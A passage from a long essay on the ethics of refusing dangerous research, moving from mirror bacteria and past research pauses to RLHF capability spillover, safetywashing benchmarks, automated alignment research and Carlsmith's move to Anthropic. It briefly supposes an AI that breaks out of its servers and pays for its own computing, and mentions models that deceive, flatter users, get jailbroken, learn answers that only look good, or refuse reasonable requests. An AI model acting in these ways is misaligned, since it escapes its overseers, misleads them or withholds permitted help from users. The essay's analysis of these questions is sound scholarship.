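Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade working towards a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. He thinks it could produce useful medicines more efficiently than current chemical methods, and that it is far from a living organism. Adamala would draw the line at the ribosome because she thinks getting from there to an organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that he would shorten his estimate of 10 to 30 years if Zhu succeeded.

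Some critics object that a ban would give up medical benefits. Mirror molecules do have medical uses. The Straits Times cites etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines that contain at least one right-handed amino acid. But chemists made these drugs without a mirror organism. Although Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria might help manufacture such molecules, they reply that there are other ways to make them.

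Ellington's broader worry is what else people might prevent by stopping a line of research 25 years before it becomes dangerous. The transistor, for example, led to computers and the internet. Nobody can know this in advance, which is a reason to keep any ban narrow. That uncertainty is a better argument for allowing some of Zhu's research than for allowing anyone to make a mirror bacterium.

Creating a mirror bacterium would avert little harm that other methods could not, and it would put almost everything alive at risk. It therefore fails the earlier test even if k, the extra weight on harm done, is only 1, so that doing harm counts as no worse than failing to prevent it. A utilitarian and a follower of Foot would both refuse. So although nearly everyone involved refused, the episode is poor evidence that refusing is the stronger duty.

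The mirror ribosome is a better test because it could help patients but also bring researchers closer to creating a dangerous organism. Under Forge's rule for foreseeable misuse, Zhu could count treating disease in favour of the work, since that prevents harm, but he would have to justify the work as if its purpose were to create the organism. Someone who gave the two duties equal weight would approve it for a much smaller medical benefit.

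### Whether someone less careful will go ahead

The geneticist George Church, who signed the warning, has said that someone “sufficiently mischievous” could already start on mirror bacteria from published work. Glass thinks a drug company might one day promise to build a perfectly contained version. The older chemist in Williams's example would say that the scientists who stopped have only left the job to such people.

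How serious this is depends on the size of the field. Suppose that n groups could do the work, and that each independently has a probability s of continuing to refuse. The chance that all of them refuse is

sⁿ.

If each group's chance of refusing, s, is 95%, the chance that all refuse is 77% for five groups but only 0.6% for a hundred. For a hundred groups to have a 90% chance of all refusing, each would have to be about 99.9% reliable. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that very few laboratories are interested in creating mirror life, so the chance that all of them refuse is good from the start. The groups' decisions are also not fully independent. When leading scientists publicly explain why they are refusing, others find it easier to refuse, which is the spiral Glover hoped for.

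Funders can raise s further. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, argues that funders and publishers should now enforce the rules because scientific careers depend on funding and publication. Enforcement would stop only what she calls legitimate progress, but a rogue group would still need large sums and major technical advances, and the longer respectable laboratories stay out, the more of that work it would have to do by itself. Signatories of the warning concede in Think Global Health that refusal will protect nobody once the technology is easy, and they call for lasting policy.

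Stopping is also easier because nobody gains safety by being the first to make mirror bacteria. Rotblat's reason for joining the bomb project therefore does not apply. A country that feared another's mirror bacteria could not protect itself by releasing its own, because they would infect its own people and crops.

### Two earlier pauses in biology

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules, stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and later relaxed those guidelines as experience made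 the dangers seem smaller.

Asilomar was less orderly than its reputation suggests. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that participants did not start setting guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later complained that his colleagues were deferring research because of “unknown and unquantifiable dangers”.

The bird flu pause began in January 2012, after two groups had made H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while they explained the benefits and governments reviewed the rules. The pause lasted about a year, and the researchers then resumed work in countries that had settled their safety requirements. Critics still thought the experiments too dangerous. The US government paused funding for some similar research from 2014 to 2017.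 Lentzos says a number of papers came out immediately after that pause ended, as if work had continued in the background. But the government had exempted some projects, so the papers do not show that anyone broke the rules.

Both groups of scientists paused work they wanted to resume, and resumed it once there were rules. The mirror biologists, by contrast, set no date for starting again. They can probably keep abstaining more easily because few people have much use for a mirror bacterium. Adamala describes a harder case. She thinks nobody should edit the genes of human embryos, but doubts she could resist if it would lower her own children's risk of Alzheimer's disease.

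### What AI research has and lacks

| Condition that helps a joint refusal hold | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts broadly agree about the danger | Mostly, with some dissent | No |
| Few groups can do the work | Yes | Yes, if one counts companies |
| The people refusing decide what gets built | Largely, as heads of laboratories | Rarely |
| The dangerous thing does not exist yet | Yes | In part |
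| Stopping costs little | Yes | No |
| There is a clear line to stop at | For the organism, but not for its components | No |
| Funders or governments can enforce it | In part | Governments could, but developers have private money |

AI researchers can warn the public together, as some company staff did in a letter in July 2026. An agreement between companies would also be easier to monitor because there are few frontier developers. But Ines could not end a training run just by deciding to, as Adamala could with her project. Even if Ines and every colleague who shared her fears refused to work on pretraining, executives could hire replacements, unless so many people refused that too few capable ones were left.

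Adamala thinks AI is "out of the box already" and says she would not want to put it back. When she spoke, she had not written a line of code in over a year because ChatGPT did it for her. She also notes that nobody lost billions of dollars over mirror life, and that it is harder to persuade people to restrict a technology that already makes them money.

Her interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that AI has only partly been built, comparing today's systems to mirror molecules and an AI that could break out of its servers and earn money to pay for its own computing to a mirror organism. Researchers could then keep building the first kind and refuse to build the second. Adamala found this intuitively sensible but expected such a line to be much harder to draw for AI. A bacterium either reproduces or it does not, but AI systems become more independent gradually, and each increase can make a better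 product, so the dispute over mirror ribosomes would come up again at every step.

Ines might offer to refuse if enough of her colleagues do the same. This would avoid the problem of being replaced, since nobody would have to leave until enough people were leaving to matter. But if she took the pretraining job while she waited for signatures, she would be doing work she thinks nobody should do.

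## Training models on human feedback: safety work that also made AI more capable

The scientists who stopped trying to create mirror bacteria could still study the danger. AI safety researchers often cannot separate safety work from capability work, because a method that makes a model behave better may also make it more useful. Capability gains that result from safety work are called capability spillover. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as both standard on current models and commercially valuable.

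### How the training works

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In one example, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. The model replied with more requests for stories. RLHF corrects this in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
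2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answer people will prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

The reward model learns from comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each a mark. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

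e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. If they choose A less often, training brings the scores closer together. Once the reward model predicts well, it can score far more answers than people could read. But it learns only what people prefer, so the language model may also learn to write answers that look good but aren't.

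### From backflips to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried the method, without its first step, on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, although nobody had worked out how to specify a good backflip in code.

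The 2017 paper already had both a safety aim and a capability aim. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said they wanted to address the concern that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from human values. They also wrote that reinforcement learning could have a much larger impact if it no longer needed a precisely specified goal.

Five years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied all three steps to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time.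 Training this larger InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

Some of the improvement was in safety. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that called for using only the information supplied, and it wrote about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful. But it also followed harmful instructions, producing much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. It did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax and largely removed by mixing in some of the original training. RLHF had therefore made the model's knowledge much easier for customers to use while adding little to it.

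OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had trained the model by the same methods as InstructGPT, with slightly different data, and credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers (OpenAI, 2022). ChatGPT also became a major commercial success, and people who feared advanced AI began to argue about whether the safety researchers behind RLHF had made things worse.

### Did the research do more good than harm?

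Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until he left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that the early work had been worth doing. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so few cared about the deeper problems with doing so. He thought researchers had to build the simple version before they could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, rely on the same components.

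Christiano denied that RLHF had greatly sped up AI. He guessed that his own work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly do not try to advance capabilities, so he expected them to add little by accident. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. In his view, a week's delay in 2018 would have helped little, because so few people were working to reduce the risk.

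He thought each project done in the name of safety needed an argument that it addressed a real failure, and that RLHF research would have little value if training on human judgments could not work for very capable systems.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy for ordinary people to use.

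InstructGPT's results give Habryka some support here. The contractors preferred it about 73% of the time to a version that had only learned to imitate good answers, although this does not show how much customers would have paid for the improvement. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess.

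Christiano and Habryka ended up disagreeing less than they had first seemed to. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's figure, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks. Neither could measure these effects. Habryka was at least as worried that large, less careful companies had joined the race.

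They also disagreed about whether others would have done the work anyway. Christiano said someone would certainly have developed RLHF sooner or later. Habryka recalled that people who defended the research had also called it valuable because it might not otherwise have happened. These two defenses partly conflict. As with Ines and the next candidate for her job, if others would have done the same work a year later, the researchers are responsible for only a year's worth of both the safety benefits and the spillover into capabilities.

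### Measuring safety separately from capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for spillover in the tests that researchers use to measure safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that best separates the models. This score explained about 71% of the variation.

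Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
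| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
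| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore raise those scores by training a larger model and present that as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. MT-Bench is the most relevant test for RLHF because it measures the quality that RLHF trains for. The negative figures show that more capable models did worse on some tests, since they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

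The study compared finished models, so it cannot show that any particular safety project made a model more capable. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a test is useless. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, although the two had the same design and size. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can isolate a real improvement by holding the model constant, but they think people tend to drop this precaution once a test becomes popular. The study also left out areas without established tests, including research on how models work internally and on finding hidden backdoors. Some of the safety work with the least spillover may be in those areas.

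### Alignment research done by AI

More recent safety training still mixes the two aims. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) addresses the problem that a model trained too hard to be harmless refuses reasonable requests. Its method rewards a model for helping as much as it safely can with questions that have both good and bad uses, and for holding back more practical detail as the possible harm grows. If this works, the model is safer and also a better product.

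AI systems now do some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People might one day face the same problem in supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people reached 0.23 in seven days. After five more days, agents running Anthropic's model Claude reached 0.97, for about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

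The agents scored higher when they got more of the strong model's ability out of it, which is also what a company wants from capabilities research. Safety researchers want this so that people can supervise AI they do not fully understand, but the same method would serve either purpose.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task with less obvious spillover into capabilities. The agents had to reduce ten failures in a model, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving its general ability. The best methods reduced the failures significantly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the tests only approximate misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody had checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

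AI agents used for safety research can also advance capabilities. A system that can propose a training method, run the experiment and check the result could probably do the same for capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that such automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure.

### Intended and foreseen effects

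A rule against any contribution to dangerous capabilities would have forbidden RLHF and would forbid much of the safety work done since. Anyone who finds that too strict needs a further test, such as the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It permits an act with a good effect and a bad one if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the bad. Military ethicists use it to distinguish a pilot who bombs an arms factory, foreseeing that some people living nearby will die, from one who bombs those people to frighten their government.

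Christiano's work seems to pass the condition on intention, since he wanted to make AI safer and merely foresaw some acceleration. It is less clear whether it passes the condition on means. Ouyang and colleagues argue that companies may not adopt a safety method that makes their models worse, and count it in RLHF's favour that it reduces performance so little. If a method spreads because it is good for business, its commercial appeal is part of how it makes AI safer. A defender can answer that the harm is the earlier arrival of dangerous systems, which does nothing to spread the method, rather than the commercial appeal itself.

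The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone in AI intends a catastrophe. An engineer on a pretraining team wants a better model and would be horrified if it killed people. If the doctrine rules out only intending harm, it permits pretraining as readily as safety work. A stricter version could require her to aim at safety, but then if two people did identical work on RLHF, only the one who wanted to improve the product would be acting wrongly. That may be a fair judgment of their characters, but their work would put other people in the same danger. The doctrine therefore has to separate acceptable projects from the others by its condition that the good must be large enough.

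### How much safety for how much capability

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, the capability frontier is how capable the most advanced AI is, and the safety range is how capable AI can be while people can still make it safe. Safety research extends the range, and capabilities research advances the frontier. AI becomes dangerous when the frontier passes the end of the range.

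A safety project helps if it extends the range by more than it advances the frontier. Suppose the frontier is at 50 and advances by 10 a year, while the range ends at 60 and extends by 5 a year. The frontier will catch up in two years. A project that extends the range by 2 and advances the frontier by 1 widens the gap from 10 to 11, so the frontier takes 2.2 years to catch up. If the project instead extended the range by 1 and advanced the frontier by 2, the gap would shrink to 9 and the frontier would catch up in 1.8 years.

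Being safer than most AI research is not enough to justify a project. In this example, AI research as a whole extends the range by half as much as it advances the frontier. A project that added 0.8 to the range and 1 to the frontier would have a better ratio but still bring the crossing closer. Ines should prefer it to ordinary capabilities work but turn it down if her alternative is teaching mathematics.

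Someone who gives extra weight to harm they cause themselves would set a higher standard. If the weight k is 3, as in the earlier examples, even the project that adds 2 to the range and 1 to the frontier fails. Unruh's argument suggests that the harm needs no extra weight, because the overall risk to the same people goes down. If so, the project passes.

The main practical problem is that nobody can measure these quantities well. Researchers can show an advance in capability by having a model do something new, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety research has to show what a model cannot be made to do, even by someone trying hard. Researchers can therefore easily overlook a real gain in safety, or be too hopeful about one that no test has confirmed.

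In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he explains his move to a frontier company in 2025, Carlsmith calls parts of the AI safety community “overly purist/deontological/fastidious” about safety research spilling over into capabilities, though he grants that there are arguments on both sides. He is probably right about most projects. If safety research is a small share of AI work and most of it adds little to capabilities, a researcher who drops a promising idea for fear of spillover usually gives up a benefit larger than the harm she prevents.

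RLHF is still a reason for some caution, because a few safety projects may cause most of the spillover into capabilities, and researchers may not recognise them in advance. It would have been hard to guess in 2017 that teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip would lead to ChatGPT. Speeding up AI development may also do more damage now than when Christiano began. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to work with AI systems at each level of ability. Losing a week mattered little in 2018, when few people worked on the risk, but it matters more when AI agents can do hundreds of hours of alignment research in that time.

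### Publishing the results

A researcher might instead accept capability gains from safety work only if she can control who benefits, by deciding what to publish. Anthropic released the software from its August 2026 study so that others could use it to align their own models. But publishing a method also spreads any capability gain that comes with it.

The effect of publishing a method also depends on who publishes it. If the company with the most capable model publishes a method it already uses, the frontier doesn't advance and its rivals can become safer, though they may also catch up and push the leader to move faster. If an outside institute publishes the same method, the leading company may use it to advance the frontier. Keeping a method secret prevents it from advancing capabilities only if nobody uses it. If Ines worked on a company's safety team, an unpublished method could still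 go into the company's next model, and her employer alone would have the advantage.

Remmelt Ellen, who opposes safety research at these companies, adds that colleagues who hear what a model might be able to do may try to build that capability, possibly before anything is published. His *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn those models into products. This criticism fits RLHF well but applies less to a better test for deception, which would hardly make a model more useful. Ines would have good reason to publish such a test because it adds much more to safety than to capability. Deciding whether to publish therefore depends on the same comparison as deciding whether to do the work.

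If that comparison decides which safety work is acceptable, the duty to refuse becomes much less definite. Ines can tell whether she has joined a pretraining team, but to judge whether a safety project adds too much capability, she has to make the same uncertain estimates that the duty to help requires. She could rely less on these estimates by choosing problems that making models larger does not solve, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. If the company asked her to make its model more helpful and called that alignment, she would need a specific reason to think the work prevented a serious failure.

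## Joining a frontier company to work on safety: Joe Carlsmith's decision in 2025

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job much like the one Ines is considering on a company's safety team. He left Open Philanthropy, where he had studied advanced AI and its dangers for almost seven years, to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. According to Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on Claude's constitution, the document describing how the company wants Claude to think and behave.

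In the post announcing his move, Carlsmith puts the probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will play an important part in such a catastrophe, and that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone alive. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have less capable AI systems solve the problem quickly, while people struggle to check their work. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it, and the only viable justification is that someone else would otherwise build it.

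### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance. A frontier company can study the strongest models and publish what it learns, give governments credible evidence of danger, and support regulation. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and expects their value to outweigh the harm it does by intensifying the race. Today's AI industry seems to him better than it would be without Anthropic. In his notes, he adds that this comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that the company may have gathered too many safety-minded people in one place. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple its business.

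But his decision does not depend on Anthropic being good for the world. He thinks it is enough if his own work there does good, and he knows people who work on AI safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. A new employee should expect, roughly, to strengthen whatever her institution is already doing. If that is harmful, she does harm too, unless her own work pushes the other way by more. Let V be the company's total effect, a the fraction by which an employee strengthens it, and w the separate effect of her own work. Joining does good if

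w + a × V > 0.

Suppose the company's overall effect on the world is −1,000 units, and a safety researcher adds 0.1% to that effect by helping the company succeed. She adds 1 unit of harm. If her research averts 5 units, her total effect is +4. A pretraining researcher does little separate good to offset that kind of harm, and she probably strengthens the company more. So whether Anthropic is good for the world matters far more to the pretraining researcher's decision than to Carlsmith's.

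The size of w is uncertain in his case. He acknowledges the objection that most of the danger comes from models disobeying their instructions, and that a better constitution might do little to prevent this. He replies that a model could cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, just as King Midas was ruined by getting what he wished for, and that much behaviour falls between obeying and disobeying. A constitution might also affect other risks, such as powerful people misusing AI.

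The formula counts only consequences. Carlsmith recognises that a job could do good on balance and still be wrong, because it breaks a moral rule or goes against a policy one would want similar people to follow. He does not argue this question in full, but reports a “reasonably strong intuition” that at least some people he knows at AI companies are right to work there. If the intuition is reliable, he says, showing that a company is harmful overall does not show that nobody should work there.

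That conclusion is modest and seems correct, since Schindler's case supports it too. But the conclusion does not show that Carlsmith's own job is permissible. Foot also relies on intuitions, but in her cases we know how many people each choice will kill. Critics of safety researchers inside AI companies dispute, among other things, how much good those researchers do. Carlsmith was also judging people he knew, shortly before he joined some of them.

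He says even less about whether he could do more good elsewhere. This was a large part of his uncertainty, but he chose not to explain his thinking. One reader objected that he might have achieved more by campaigning for an international treaty. If an outside job would have done nearly as much good, any harm he adds at Anthropic would be hard to justify. Carlsmith does answer the general argument that people should work only on restraining AI development, and do it from outside. He thinks restraint is extremely important but mostly buys time for learning how to make AI safe. He also thinks insiders can promote restraint, for instance by sharing evidence of danger. These are good reasons for some people to work inside, but they don't establish whether he should be one of them.

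### Shares, speech and endorsement

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so an employee who persuades the company to put safety before profit may lose money. A critic told Carlsmith that someone assessing Claude's constitution should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and said it was greatest for the company's leaders. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could donate money and partly for his own freedom, security and family. He also noted that if only safety staff were expected to refuse shares, and the company didn't make up the difference in cash, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs and some good researchers would choose capabilities.

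Before joining, he negotiated what he could say in public. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some informal pressure. The formal terms matter because companies have silenced people before. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Carlsmith says Anthropic once had similar secret agreements but has dropped them.

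He also worried that his presence would lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should. He wrote his post partly to prevent this by explaining how far he endorses the company. He trusts it more than some competitors, but he disagrees with its typical staff member about how likely AI is to escape human control, and he might push harder for regulation. This explanation probably helps with readers who follow AI safety closely, but less with customers or legislators who hear only that a well-known critic of the technology now works there. The psychologists' association gave military interrogations a similar appearance of care, whatever individual psychologists thought of them.

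Rotblat's experience suggests that anyone in such a job should decide beforehand what would make them leave. The only condition Carlsmith names is being unable to do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, which he will treat as a strong reason to leave. He sets no comparable condition for danger. He thinks Anthropic may at some point need to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would, but he doesn't describe how anyone would recognise that point.

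### Complicity as joining a shared project

Carlsmith's formula leaves out the idea that joining a harmful project can be wrong even if one person's work changes nothing. Christopher Kutz defends this idea in his book *Complicity*. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains it using the Allied firebombing of Dresden. About 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 planes, and the fire would have killed just as many people if one plane had stayed behind, so each airman can truthfully say that he made no difference. Levine would not accuse any individual airman of homicide, but thinks something would be morally wrong with one who said that he therefore didn't care.

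Kutz holds that people are accountable for harm that others do when they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). Taking part means intending to do one's share of something a group does together, and a person can do this without wanting the harm. In one of Kutz's examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. He may dislike this, but he is complicit because he keeps working with the company. In another, Miriam, a pacifist, does research in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

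Pretraining staff fit this account easily, because their job is to do part of a shared project, building the next model. If the model caused a catastrophe, Kutz would hold each of them accountable, even those the company could have replaced perfectly. This supports the earlier point that being replaceable reduces the harm Ines would add but not her part in the work.

For safety staff, the answer depends on which project they have joined. Someone who publishes evidence that a model is dangerous can plausibly say she has joined an effort to prevent harm, since the company's commercial project could go on without her. Carlsmith would find that harder to say, because he works on Claude's character, which is part of the product.

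Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on what people can believe about themselves, since some are very good at self-deception. She asks instead whether a person's description of her job fits what her institution makes possible. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS who prosecuted officers for corruption and for killing prisoners without orders. He took real risks and saw himself as serving justice. But the SS courts made justice impossible, so in Pauer-Studer's view he could not coherently describe his work that way, and he was complicit. No AI company's conduct compares with the crimes of the SS, but her test is still useful. Someone who calls herself a safety researcher should work where safety concerns can sometimes stop a release.

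Pauer-Studer rejects the simpler rule that anyone who works for a harmful organisation is complicit in what it does, because some members try to subvert the organisation. She still thinks staying in their posts may count against them. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, is stricter than Kutz because he treats knowing participation as enough for blame. On his view, Carlsmith could not escape blame merely by having different intentions from his colleagues.

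### Complicity as a matter of degree

Other philosophers tie complicity to what a person's actions cause. John Gardner holds that accomplices make a difference through the people who commit the wrong. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, someone else's wrong. In their view, people who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it, while people who are close to a wrong but do not contribute to it are not complicit.

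Contributions between these extremes vary in degree. The table applies some of Lepora and Goodin's measures to two jobs at a frontier company.

| Measure | Pretraining researcher | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| How much the harm depends on her work | A lot for the team, less for one person | Usually little, unless the company could not sell the model without her |
| How close her work is to the harm | Fairly close, though others decide how to use the model | Distant for basic research, close if she approves releases |
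| Whether anyone can undo it | Hardly, once others have the model or the method | Easily for a test, hardly for a published method |
| Her part in the plan | She carries it out | She carries out some of it and may try to change it |
| Whether she shares the purpose | She wants a more capable model | She may want the company to slow down |

Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out the formula with which they combine such measures. Let B be how bad the wrong is, C the size of the person's contribution, and S how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. R is her responsibility, which depends on whether she acts voluntarily and knows that she is contributing to a wrong. Her blame is

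R × B × C + R × S.

Suppose B is 10 and both researchers fully understand what they are doing, so R is 1. If C is 0.3 and S is 1 for the pretraining researcher, her blame is 4. If C is 0.05 and S is 0 for the safety researcher, her blame is 0.5. The figures are invented, but they show how two employees of one company can be complicit to very different degrees. Understanding the danger also increases a person's blame. If the pretraining researcher had some excuse for not seeing the danger and her R fell to 0.5, her blame would be only 2. Carlsmith has no such excuse, so he bears more blame than a less informed colleague would for the same contribution.

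All this assumes that the company is doing something wrong. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic is good for the world on balance, but a project with good expected results can still wrong the people it endangers without their agreement. He seems to see this problem, since he says that no company should be in a position to impose this risk. He therefore has to address whether Anthropic is wronging people, even if he sets aside whether it does more good than harm.

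Even if a frontier company's work is wrong, taking part in it could be justified. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, though it remains wrong in itself. Their example is aid workers who can feed starving people only by also supplying a warlord. They think it is more honest to admit that such workers contribute to a wrong than to deny it because their intentions are pure. Carlsmith comes close to this attitude when he says that everyone who joins Anthropic should face the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. But unlike the aid workers, who have no other way to feed people, a safety researcher can often work somewhere else.

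### The case against joining

Joe Rogero, an opponent of the race to superintelligence, tells software engineers who ask about jobs at frontier companies never to take them. He thinks most safety work at these companies either makes larger models easier to build or provides an excuse for building them, without solving the hard problems. He does not expect the companies to force safety researchers into capabilities work. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with valuable research, but expects them to use whatever they can of it to make models more capable.

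Rogero also doubts that insiders can do much in an emergency. Companies will probably let only senior staff see the most alarming results, and a new recruit is unlikely to outrank the worried people already there. An employee can usually raise the alarm only once, so she may wait too long for evidence that outsiders will find convincing. He also points out that many safety-minded people at OpenAI tried to change the company's course from within and then left. These are good objections to taking a junior job in the hope of becoming a whistleblower, but they are weaker against someone like Carlsmith, who already had a reputation and had negotiated permission to speak, or against research that is useful whether or not the company heeds it.

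In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that general safety methods cannot keep up while other engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. Managers can also order a safety researcher to do work she never agreed to, and dismiss her if she refuses. He adds that appearing to take safety seriously helps companies recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and win customers.

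Part of Ellen's case is about collective action. He thinks that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at these companies, a whole community would realise that it might have to restrict the work. This bears on the policy question that Carlsmith raised and left open. One philosopher's refusal would hardly affect Anthropic, but if most safety-minded researchers refused for the same reasons, the company would lose much of its expertise and some of its reputation. It might then stop racing or race on with less careful staff. Ellen's argument depends on the first outcome being likely enough to justify risking the second, and he offers little evidence that it is.

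### Which jobs 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed, and that working at these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some people. It substantially updated its review in August 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about such jobs. Its advice now depends on the role.

| Kind of job | Advice |
|---|---|
| Research on alignment, on how models work or on how they might cause harm; policies for releasing models safely; information security | Some are probably among the most valuable jobs there are, for people who suit them |
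| Work on government policy | Often useful, but the company is helping to shape rules for itself and its competitors |
| Support for a safety team, such as coordinating it with the rest of the company | Probably often helpful |
| Building more capable models; sales, marketing, communications, fundraising, personnel and general operations | Avoid, unless one trusts the company enough to feel “awesome” about it as a force for good |

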